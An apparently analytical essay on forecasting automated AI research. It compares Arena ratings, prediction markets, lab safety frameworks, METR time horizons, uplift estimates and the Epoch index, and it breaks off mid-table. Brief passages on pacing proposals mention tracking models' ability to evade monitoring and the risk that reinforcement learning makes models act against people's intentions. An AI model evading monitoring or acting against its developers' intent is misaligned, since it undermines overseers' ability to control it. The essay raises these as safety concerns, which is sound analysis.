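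Most other forecasts of Arena ratings come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 43 cents implies a chance of about 43%. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* offered contracts on whether any model would reach 1,500, 1,550 or 1,600 before 1 January 2026. Despite the title, these thresholds are just round numbers, and the rules don't specify what a model with any of those ratings could do.

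Even when the threshold is a round number, a forecast has to specify which rating counts. The Robinhood market and a similar one on Polymarket both used ratings with style control removed. Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1500 on Chatbot Arena by Dec 31* records that 748 traders took part in the Polymarket version, and that the last trades put the chance of "no" at 99.9%. Yet Google had announced a rating of 1,501 for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Google was probably quoting the default leaderboard, which corrects for style.

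PredictMarketCap (2026) lists a rating of 1,500 as reached by 26 March 2026 in a market on Kalshi, one of the two exchanges through which Robinhood offers its contracts. If Kalshi removed style control in that market, as it did in its full-year market, the versions of the board with and without style control reached 1,500 between six weeks and four months apart.

Expectations about the trend can change quickly, as the prices for the end of 2026 show. In February, Kalshi's traders gave a 79% chance of a score of at least 1,550 and a 43% chance of at least 1,600, according to Solflare's *AI capability growth this year?*. Their median estimate was therefore around 1,590, not far below the 1,630 that the steep formula gives for the end of the year. By June, Polymarket's traders gave only a 26.5% chance of reaching 1,550, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by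 December 31?*.

The same June prices implied an 8.5% chance that a model would pass 1,700. Taken literally, they meant that if any model passed 1,550, there was about a one-in-three chance that one would also pass 1,700. Models rarely jump that far in half a year. Traders may have been allowing for a change in Arena's rules, but little money was at stake on these contracts, so the prices may have been inaccurate.

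Manifold's play-money question *Any LMArena model breaks 1700 Elo by 2027?* has unusually detailed rules. A score of 1,699 does not count, a brief spike does, and only the main text board matters. The rules also describe style control as off by default, which was no longer true by August 2025. The restriction to one board is essential because the same model can score very differently on different boards. In November 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,824 on the front-end web development board, far above every threshold in these markets, while the model had 1,503 on the text board. Gemini 4 Carbon was 23 points short of 1,550 overall but only 3 points short on Arena's ranking for hard prompts.

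Good Judgment Open avoids choosing a threshold by asking which company's model will rank first on a given day. Anyone can check the answer, and adding a constant to every rating doesn't change it. But some company will always rank first, whether or not its models can do research.

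## How milestones for automated AI research are defined

AI developers and forecasters who want to know when AI will take over AI research need a milestone that describes the research, whereas traders can settle a bet with any number they can check, including a round one. The main definitions are based on the staff that AI could replace or how much it speeds up the work, and none refers to Arena or any other preference rating.

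### Staff replaced and progress doubled

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the AI abilities requiring stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to reach its threshold for AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

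The second milestone is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. AI capabilities must improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for much of the difference. If more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, the threshold is 81 times in a year, because two normal years of progress give 9 × 9.

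Doubling progress is harder than doubling each researcher's output, since experiments also need computing power. The policy's previous wording could have meant either, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling progress.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two successive milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People might still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste.

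A Superhuman AI Researcher has that skill too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The table also includes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as they stood in 2025. Both companies revise these documents, so the current wording may differ.

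| Milestone | Quantity | Value that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Staff replaced | All research scientists and engineers |
| Anthropic, second route | Speed of progress | Twice the speed without AI's help |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help for each researcher | Equal to a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Ability, or speed of progress | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
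| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed of progress | Substantially above past rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Staff replaced | Any Google team that works on improving AI |
| Automated Coder | Staff replaced | All software engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Staff replaced | All researchers |

A forecast date applies only to the milestone it was made for. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in 2030 and the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031.

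### Judging whether progress has doubled

Even with a definition based on real work, it can be hard to tell when a company has reached the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing with US securities regulators that it had met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

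METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR was still unsure despite having access to confidential data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

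According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The range is wide partly because evaluators cannot observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. They have to estimate that from the earlier trend, then allow for other causes such as extra staff and computing power.

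Someone could look for a doubling in the pace of progress in Arena's ratings without an anchor, because this only requires comparing two growth rates. But the top rating rose far less in the year to November 2026 than in the year before, even though METR estimated that the pace of progress at one of the leading developers had roughly doubled that year.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one such measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. This measure counts tasks, so it depends on how a company divides up the work and whether easy tasks count as much as hard ones. A commenter on the AI Futures model cites an estimate that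 AI was already writing over 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of this code had low value.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

Forecasters outside the companies rely mostly on public tests, and many of them use METR's time horizons. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and times skilled people doing them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each AI model, METR fits a curve of the form

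chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. Forecasters also use a stricter 80% horizon, which for this model is one hour.

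The curve has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry curve, with a task in place of the second model. But Arena has to estimate both models' strengths from the votes, while METR can time people on a task before any AI attempts it. A model with a four-hour horizon would still have that horizon if every other AI model disappeared. Hours also have a true zero, so an eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one.

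METR's time horizon measure has flaws. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long tasks also require specialist knowledge. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect more knowledge of machine learning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that the people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. A model's measured horizon can also fall when the model improves, because doing better on short tasks can make the fitted curve steeper and move its 50% point toward shorter tasks.

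Extending the test to longer tasks is also slow, since timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. These problems make horizons less exact, but a horizon still refers to work that people do.

### Which horizon counts as automation

A time horizon has a meaning outside the set of AI models, but forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon is enough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls its choice a guess. In it, Kokotajlo asks whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Kokotajlo first estimated 3 years, then cut this to 1 year in April 2026 because of Claude Opus 4.6's performance (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland's estimate in the 2025 model was about 130 years.

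One commenter called required time horizons of both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Another defended very long horizons as a way to allow for tacit knowledge. Test tasks come with everything needed to solve them, while an engineer in a company relies on unwritten knowledge, such as why a colleague rejected the obvious design last year.

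A short horizon may also not be enough. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at tasks that take a company's research engineer a full day, but that this would make research engineering only about twice as fast.

To choose a horizon, a forecaster has to assume how much harder real work is than the test tasks, how reliable the AI must be, and how much supervision it will get. On supervision, a commenter asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with less.

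The large disagreement about the required time horizon produces a more modest disagreement about dates. A century is 1,200 times as long as a month, which is about 10 doublings. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues put the doubling time of horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. If 80% horizons grow that fast too, models will reach the longer requirement three to four years after the shorter one. By comparison, Arena ratings rising 50 points a year would take 18 years to go from 1,600 to 2,500.

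The shape of the horizon trend can affect the forecast more than the required horizon does. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. The group therefore prefers a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the model forecast the Automated Coder for 2029 with such a trend and for 2034 with steady doubling. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

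### A threshold that is easier to interpret

This uncertainty led the group to look for a measure with a clearer value at the milestone. It settled on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The calculation is

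(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.25 doublings

At 5 months each, these take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. In the group's full model, the threshold is 32 in the median case, which would delay the date by less than four months.

The current value is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and one of 1.04 gives spring 2030. Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon but harder to measure. The threshold of 20 also comes partly from a model that nobody has been able to test at that level.

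The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the assumptions for each method. The forecasters also disagreed, with overall medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Less than three months later, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, they all expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027.

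### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Uplift studies cover few models and few dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers hundreds of models since 2023 by combining their scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the method behind it, which makes no assumption about how fast AI improves. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and software looks for the values that best fit the recorded scores:

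score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The parameter *s* measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models for exams. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, so not every model has to take every test.

Suppose a 2023 model took only an easy benchmark, and a 2026 model took only a hard one. A 2024 model that scored 82% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one can link them. If s is 0.1 for both, the hard benchmark must be about 25 points harder, which puts the 2023 and 2026 models on the same scale. Arena also links old models to new ones through models in between, but its voters and prompts change along the way. A benchmark's questions can stay fixed, so researchers who still have access to an old model can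 test it again on the same questions. (Newer models may have seen some of the questions in training, which would make them look better than they are.)

The scale's origin is arbitrary, like Arena's, and so is its unit, because doubling every C and D while halving s changes no predicted score. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, without margins of error, so these two models evidently fix the scale, making one point a twentieth of the gap between them.

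No ECI value marks automated AI research. But ECI puts benchmarks on the same scale as models, while Arena's scale contains only models. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and anyone can look up what that benchmark tests.

Epoch AI finds that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that research ability has grown steadily. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point has recently multiplied AI's speed-up of research by a larger factor than before. Extrapolating this gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If they are right, a conversion from ECI to research speed based on older models would give a date that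 is too late. A conversion based on Arena ratings could have the same problem.

### Measures that could trigger a slowdown

Developers may need a measure of progress for policy as well as for forecasting. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

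Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Software calculates it by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

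Loss does not depend on voters or other models, so *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) could compare 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of the company's code. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

Even pre-training perplexity, a well-defined measure, has no known level that corresponds to automated research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged, including "detachment from actionable evaluations" and the fact that nobody knows how low loss can go.

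Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. (Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the index, cautions that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.)

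The second drawback is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

Third, a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, in which case AI research could become automated without any further fall in loss.

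According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only the last directly measures progress toward the milestone, and the list does not include preference ratings.

Developers could set a limit without an anchor by agreeing to stop at today's loss. Larsen and colleagues would support that, since they think there is already good reason to slow down. Forecasters, however, need an anchor to estimate how far away the milestone is.

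Forecasters who disagree about whether automation requires a horizon of a month or a century can examine projects of those lengths and ask what an AI that completes them still couldn't do. They can argue about an uplift of 20 by studying how engineers spend their time, or about an ECI score by looking at the benchmarks near it. They have no such work to examine for Arena text ratings. If one forecaster thinks a rating of 1,700 is enough for automated research and another thinks it takes 2,500, they have to use some other measure to settle the disagreement.

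## Ratings and research ability compared in 2025 and 2026

If a rating can stand in for research ability, two models with the same rating should be about equally useful for research. Forecasters can check this because Arena's text leaderboard now has several near-ties between models released months apart.

### Six Anthropic models within five points

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had a text rating of 1,503, according to IT之家. Arena's own page for 22 November put Fable 5.2 one point lower. Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard on 6 February, according to Arena's changelog, and its 84,188 votes gave it a margin of error of 3 points. Fable 5.2 was new, with 5,216 votes and a margin of 9 points. These margins allow a true gap of nine or ten points in either direction, but a ten-point gap would give the better model an expected score of only 51%.

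Four more Anthropic models had almost the same rating that week: Opus 4.7 (1,501), Fable 5.1 (1,503), Fable 5 (1,504) and Opus 5.5 (1,506). Anthropic released all six between February and November, so voters have barely distinguished between models released up to nine months apart.

Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 were compared at different effort settings, which control how long a model works on a problem before answering. Opus 4.6 ran at High and Fable 5.2 at Max, a higher setting. On the web-development board a week earlier, IT之家 listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,772 with the xHigh setting and 1,715 with High, a difference of 57 points. If extra effort also raises ratings in everyday chat, Fable 5.2 matched Opus 4.6's rating only because it ran at a higher setting.

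### Equal ratings, unequal help with research

Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 make a cleaner comparison because both ran at High on the text board. Arena listed them at 1,505 and 1,506 in September, and their ratings were also one point apart in November.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with the same two models. METR randomly assigned each person one of the models and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

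Random assignment kept the most skilled engineers from choosing the newest model, which could have made it look better than it is. But the figure of 1.8 is rough because this was a pilot on a single task, and the effort settings may have differed from Arena's. The task also had an obvious measure of success. AI researchers often have to decide what to measure, and the pilot did not test whether Fable 5 helps more with that. Still, speeding up training code is real AI engineering, and the text ratings showed no sign of such a large difference in how helpful the two models would be.

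Epoch AI's index of benchmark results shows a similar difference. The table lists every model in both IT之家's text rankings for 9 to 15 November and Epoch AI's data, which run to 1 September 2026.

| Model | Text rating | Epoch index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
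| Kimi K3 | 1,487 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,484 | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,482 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |

Fable 5 is 7.5 index points above Opus 4.6, and their intervals don't overlap. The leading index score has been rising by 14 points a year, so this gap is about six months of progress, but the two models' preference ratings differ by one point.

The correlation between the two columns of scores is only 0.19. Without Fable 5 it is strongly negative, mainly because Opus 4.8 has the lowest rating of the six models and the second-highest index score. The index intervals of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 overlap, so Opus 4.8 may not be more capable. But a forecaster who relied on the ratings would conclude that it was clearly weaker, which the benchmarks don't support.

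Fable 5.2 came out too late for these data. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on Epoch's index. Fable 5.2 must therefore score at least about as high as Fable 5, which is some seven points above Opus 4.6, the model Fable 5.2 ties with on Arena. Hong also tested both leaders and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, so a high index score doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job either.

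### One year on two scales

The top text rating was 1,501 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,527 a year later. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the 26-point gain would give Gemini 4 Carbon an expected score of 54% against the previous year's leader.

Time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take skilled people, grew much more. The longest that METR had measured by mid-January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A year after that release, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, more than five times as long. They also put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make horizons about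 ten times as long in a year. Because the two measurements used different tasks, the true increase could be anywhere from five to ten times, or somewhat outside that range.

Time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Cotra gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks in METR's older set were long enough to challenge the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that results above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. METR (2026) also corrected a modeling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

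The growth rate is more dependable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human working times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error shared by every horizon cancels out of their ratios, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The people METR timed on long tasks were more skilled, which could still change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

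A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If this also holds for METR's newest tasks, the rise in horizon from 5 to 27 hours reflects a substantial gain in ability.

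Ratings are measured in points and time horizons in hours, so a small rise in one doesn't contradict a large rise in the other. A forecaster can use both if each doubling of the horizon always corresponds to the same number of points. Between May and November 2025, the leader's rating rose from 1,446 to 1,501. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons doubled about 1.7 times in those six months, so each doubling corresponded to about 33 points.

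A forecaster who applied this rate a year later would have taken the 26-point rise in ratings to mean 0.8 doublings, enough to lengthen a five-hour horizon to just under nine hours. METR measured up to 27 hours. Each doubling that year came with a rise of only 8 to 11 rating points, depending on which estimate of horizon growth is right.

The same calculation with Epoch AI's trend line gives about 8 rating points per index point from May to November 2025, and about 2 in the following year. The trend line is an extrapolation after June 2026. Changes to Arena's rules could account for some of the drop, but the drop would have misled a forecaster whatever its cause.

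Forecasts of time horizons in hours did better than forecasts of Arena ratings. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, prediction-market traders' median forecast for the top Arena rating was around 1,590, and in late November they were still 63 points too high.

Arena's public ratings also leave out the models that AI companies keep for themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. One of Anthropic's system cards (the report a developer publishes with a new model) gives an estimated speed-up in progress of about 1.7 times. Including the company's latest internal models raised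 the estimate to about 1.9 times. Automated AI research would probably begin with such internal models, so even a public rating that measured research ability perfectly could show it late.

### The same models on other boards

The top models differ across Arena's own boards. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which ran at High on all three boards.

| Board | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
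|---|---|---|
| Text, 16 to 22 November | 1,503 (Max) | 1,527 |
| Web development, 16 to 22 November | 1,824 (xHigh) | 1,769 |
| Agents, 9 to 15 November | 30.5% (Max) | 16.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon has an expected score of 53% against Fable 5.2 on text, but Fable 5.2 has an expected score of 58% against Gemini 4 Carbon on web development.

These expected scores can be compared across boards because each comes from a rating gap within one board, but the ratings themselves cannot. Fable 5.2 has 321 more points on web development than on text. If the two boards shared a scale, it would have an expected score of 86% against itself instead of 50%. Each board's scale has its own zero, and the board's mix of prompts and ties affects the size of a point.

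Opus 4.6, which tied with Fable 5.2 on text, also joined the web-development board in February. By November it was not in the top ten, where the lowest rating was 1,743. If Opus 4.6 was still listed, it was at least 81 points behind Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2's expected score against it would be 61% or more. Fable 5.2's higher effort setting may explain part of that gap.

Arena launched its agent board in June 2026 to rank models on longer jobs that involve using tools. Instead of ratings, the board combines several signs of how a session went, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. IT之家 reports the combined result as a percentage of "net improvement". In the week of 16 to 22 November, Fable 5.2 led with 27.4% and Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%.

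This board is closer to research work than everyday chat, but its results also depend on scoring rules. Until 30 September, Arena's "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena now also rewards models for getting things right the first time. On 12 October it changed how it scores errors in command-line work, and many models' scores shifted. Fable 5.2's result fell by three percentage points in a week. Someone extrapolating from the agent board would have to correct for such changes and would still need to know which percentage corresponds to automated research.

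### Why text ratings bunched together

One likely reason is that easy prompts hide differences between models on harder work. The first and tenth models were 81 points apart on the web-development board, compared with 26 on the text board, which supports this explanation.

Easy prompts can shrink the gap between a stronger model and a weaker one, but they can't put the weaker one ahead. Opus 4.8 was rated 21 points below Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.8 is at least as capable, voters must have liked something other than capability in the older model. Tone is a plausible explanation, since Arena's style correction covers only length and formatting.

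Changes to Arena's rules are a weaker explanation for ties on a single day, because Arena calculates all the ratings on a board together. However, most of the votes for Opus 4.6 are probably months old, while all of those for Fable 5.2 are recent. The vote count for Opus 4.6 fell by 187 between the two November weeks, so Arena was removing its old votes faster than it was adding new ones. The two models may rarely have been compared directly, in which case their tie depends on results against other models. This could hide a modest gap between them, but it doesn't explain why six Anthropic models ended up within five points of each other.

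Developers may also have concentrated on coding and agent work. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If most of the year's gains were in such tasks, everyday chat may hardly have improved, and flat text ratings would be correct. This focus and easy prompts together probably explain most of the bunching in text ratings, since the same models are much further apart on web development and Epoch's index.

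A skeptic could argue instead that the benchmarks exaggerate progress and the ratings show how little general ability has improved. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from public benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

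This is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of a researcher's job. It is a weaker defense of the ratings, because they also did not reflect some progress on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score them. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The text rating of Opus 5.5 is only 5 points higher than that of the model that led in the previous November.

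### Where ratings and benchmarks agree

Up to 2024, ratings were related to benchmark scores closely enough to improve Pimpale and colleagues' predictions of open models' scores. The relation still holds between models that are far apart. StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B is last on the text board and has the lowest score in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, rated 1,442 in 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, much shorter than the estimate for Opus 4.6.

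Two measures can be strongly related across a wide range but only weakly related within a narrow part of it. Age predicts height well among children aged two to twelve, but it doesn't help predict which of two children born in the same week is taller. The six models in the earlier table are within 22 rating points of each other, so a low correlation among them is not surprising.

This doesn't account for the whole mismatch. In September, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b was 188 rating points below Opus 4.6 and about 18 points below it on Epoch's index, or roughly 10 rating points for each index point. At that rate, Fable 5's lead of 7.5 index points would predict a rating lead of about 78 points, but the actual lead was one point. The index score of gpt-oss-20b is uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval would imply a rating lead of about 50 points. The relation between ratings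 and benchmarks has therefore become much flatter at the top of the board, which is the part a forecaster has to extrapolate from.

A 200-point gap is still good evidence about which of two models is better at research, but a 20-point gap is almost no evidence. This makes it hard to find a rating threshold for research automation, even after the fact. If Fable 5.2 turned out to be the first public model that could take over some part of AI research, its text rating of 1,503 wouldn't work as a threshold, because eight other models had at least that rating in the same week. One of them had been on the leaderboard since February.

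## Three attempts to give ratings a fixed point

These near-ties would matter less if some point on the rating scale corresponded to a fact outside the pool of AI models. People have tried to set such a point using voters' idea of an acceptable answer, old models that never change, and contests between AI and human professionals.

### An ideal model that never loses

In 2024, endolith used "both are bad" votes, which reflect each voter's own standard, to put an imaginary "ideal model" on Arena's scale.

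When a voter called a tie, endolith counted the ideal model as tying with both real models, and when a voter pressed "both are bad", endolith counted it as beating both. The post gives no rule for votes that picked a winner, so these presumably added nothing. The ideal model could win or tie but never lose, and endolith treated its rating as an upper bound. Because the judges are people, endolith also suggested, with a question mark, that a model that always did this well would be "human-equivalent".

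If voters' standards stayed the same, the ideal model would be a useful target. Better models would get fewer "both are bad" votes, their gap to the ideal model would shrink, and a forecaster could extend the trend to the date when the gap reaches zero.

The size of the gap depends on two numbers. Let b be the share of battles that end in "both are bad" and t the share that end in a tie. Against an average opponent, the ideal model's expected score is

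score = (b + t ÷ 2) ÷ (b + t)

and in rating points its lead is

lead = 400 × log₁₀(1 + 2b ÷ t)

When b is 15.5% and t is 19%, the lead is 168 points. If ties rose to 25% and nothing else changed, the lead would shrink to 140 points, and the real models would seem closer to perfection even if the extra ties were between equally mediocre answers.

The upper bound can also fail. Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of battles in the weakest third of their data and 14.5% in the strongest third. If 19% of battles were ties in both groups, the ideal model would be 199 points above the weak models and 161 above the strong ones. Those leads are consistent only if the strong models are 38 points above the weak ones, and the true gap is almost certainly much larger. If that gap were 200 points, the best compromise would put the ideal model about 90 points above the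 strong group's average. An outstanding real model could then be rated above the ideal one.

The step from "ideal" to "human-equivalent" is weaker still. Voters can reject an answer they couldn't have written themselves, and they can accept one because they missed a mistake in it. If voters never reject a model's answers, the model satisfies the people who write prompts on Arena, but that doesn't show it can do what those people can do.

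### Standards that rose with the models

The ideal model needs voters whose standards stay put, and Chen and colleagues' study is the best test of whether they do. It treats each voter as having a threshold r. If the voter sees the two answers as having quality q_A and q_B, the voter presses "both are bad" when

the larger of q_A and q_B < r

When neither model has changed, these votes can become more common because voters raise r or because they notice more flaws, which lowers q. They can also become more common for reasons unrelated to the voters' standards, such as harder prompts, a change in how a company runs the model, or a new design for the voting page. Chen and colleagues tested for these other reasons one at a time.

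They compared each pair of unchanged models only with itself over time. Across all 2,231 pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of about 17%. The table shows the results of the main checks on that rise.

| Votes compared | Rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
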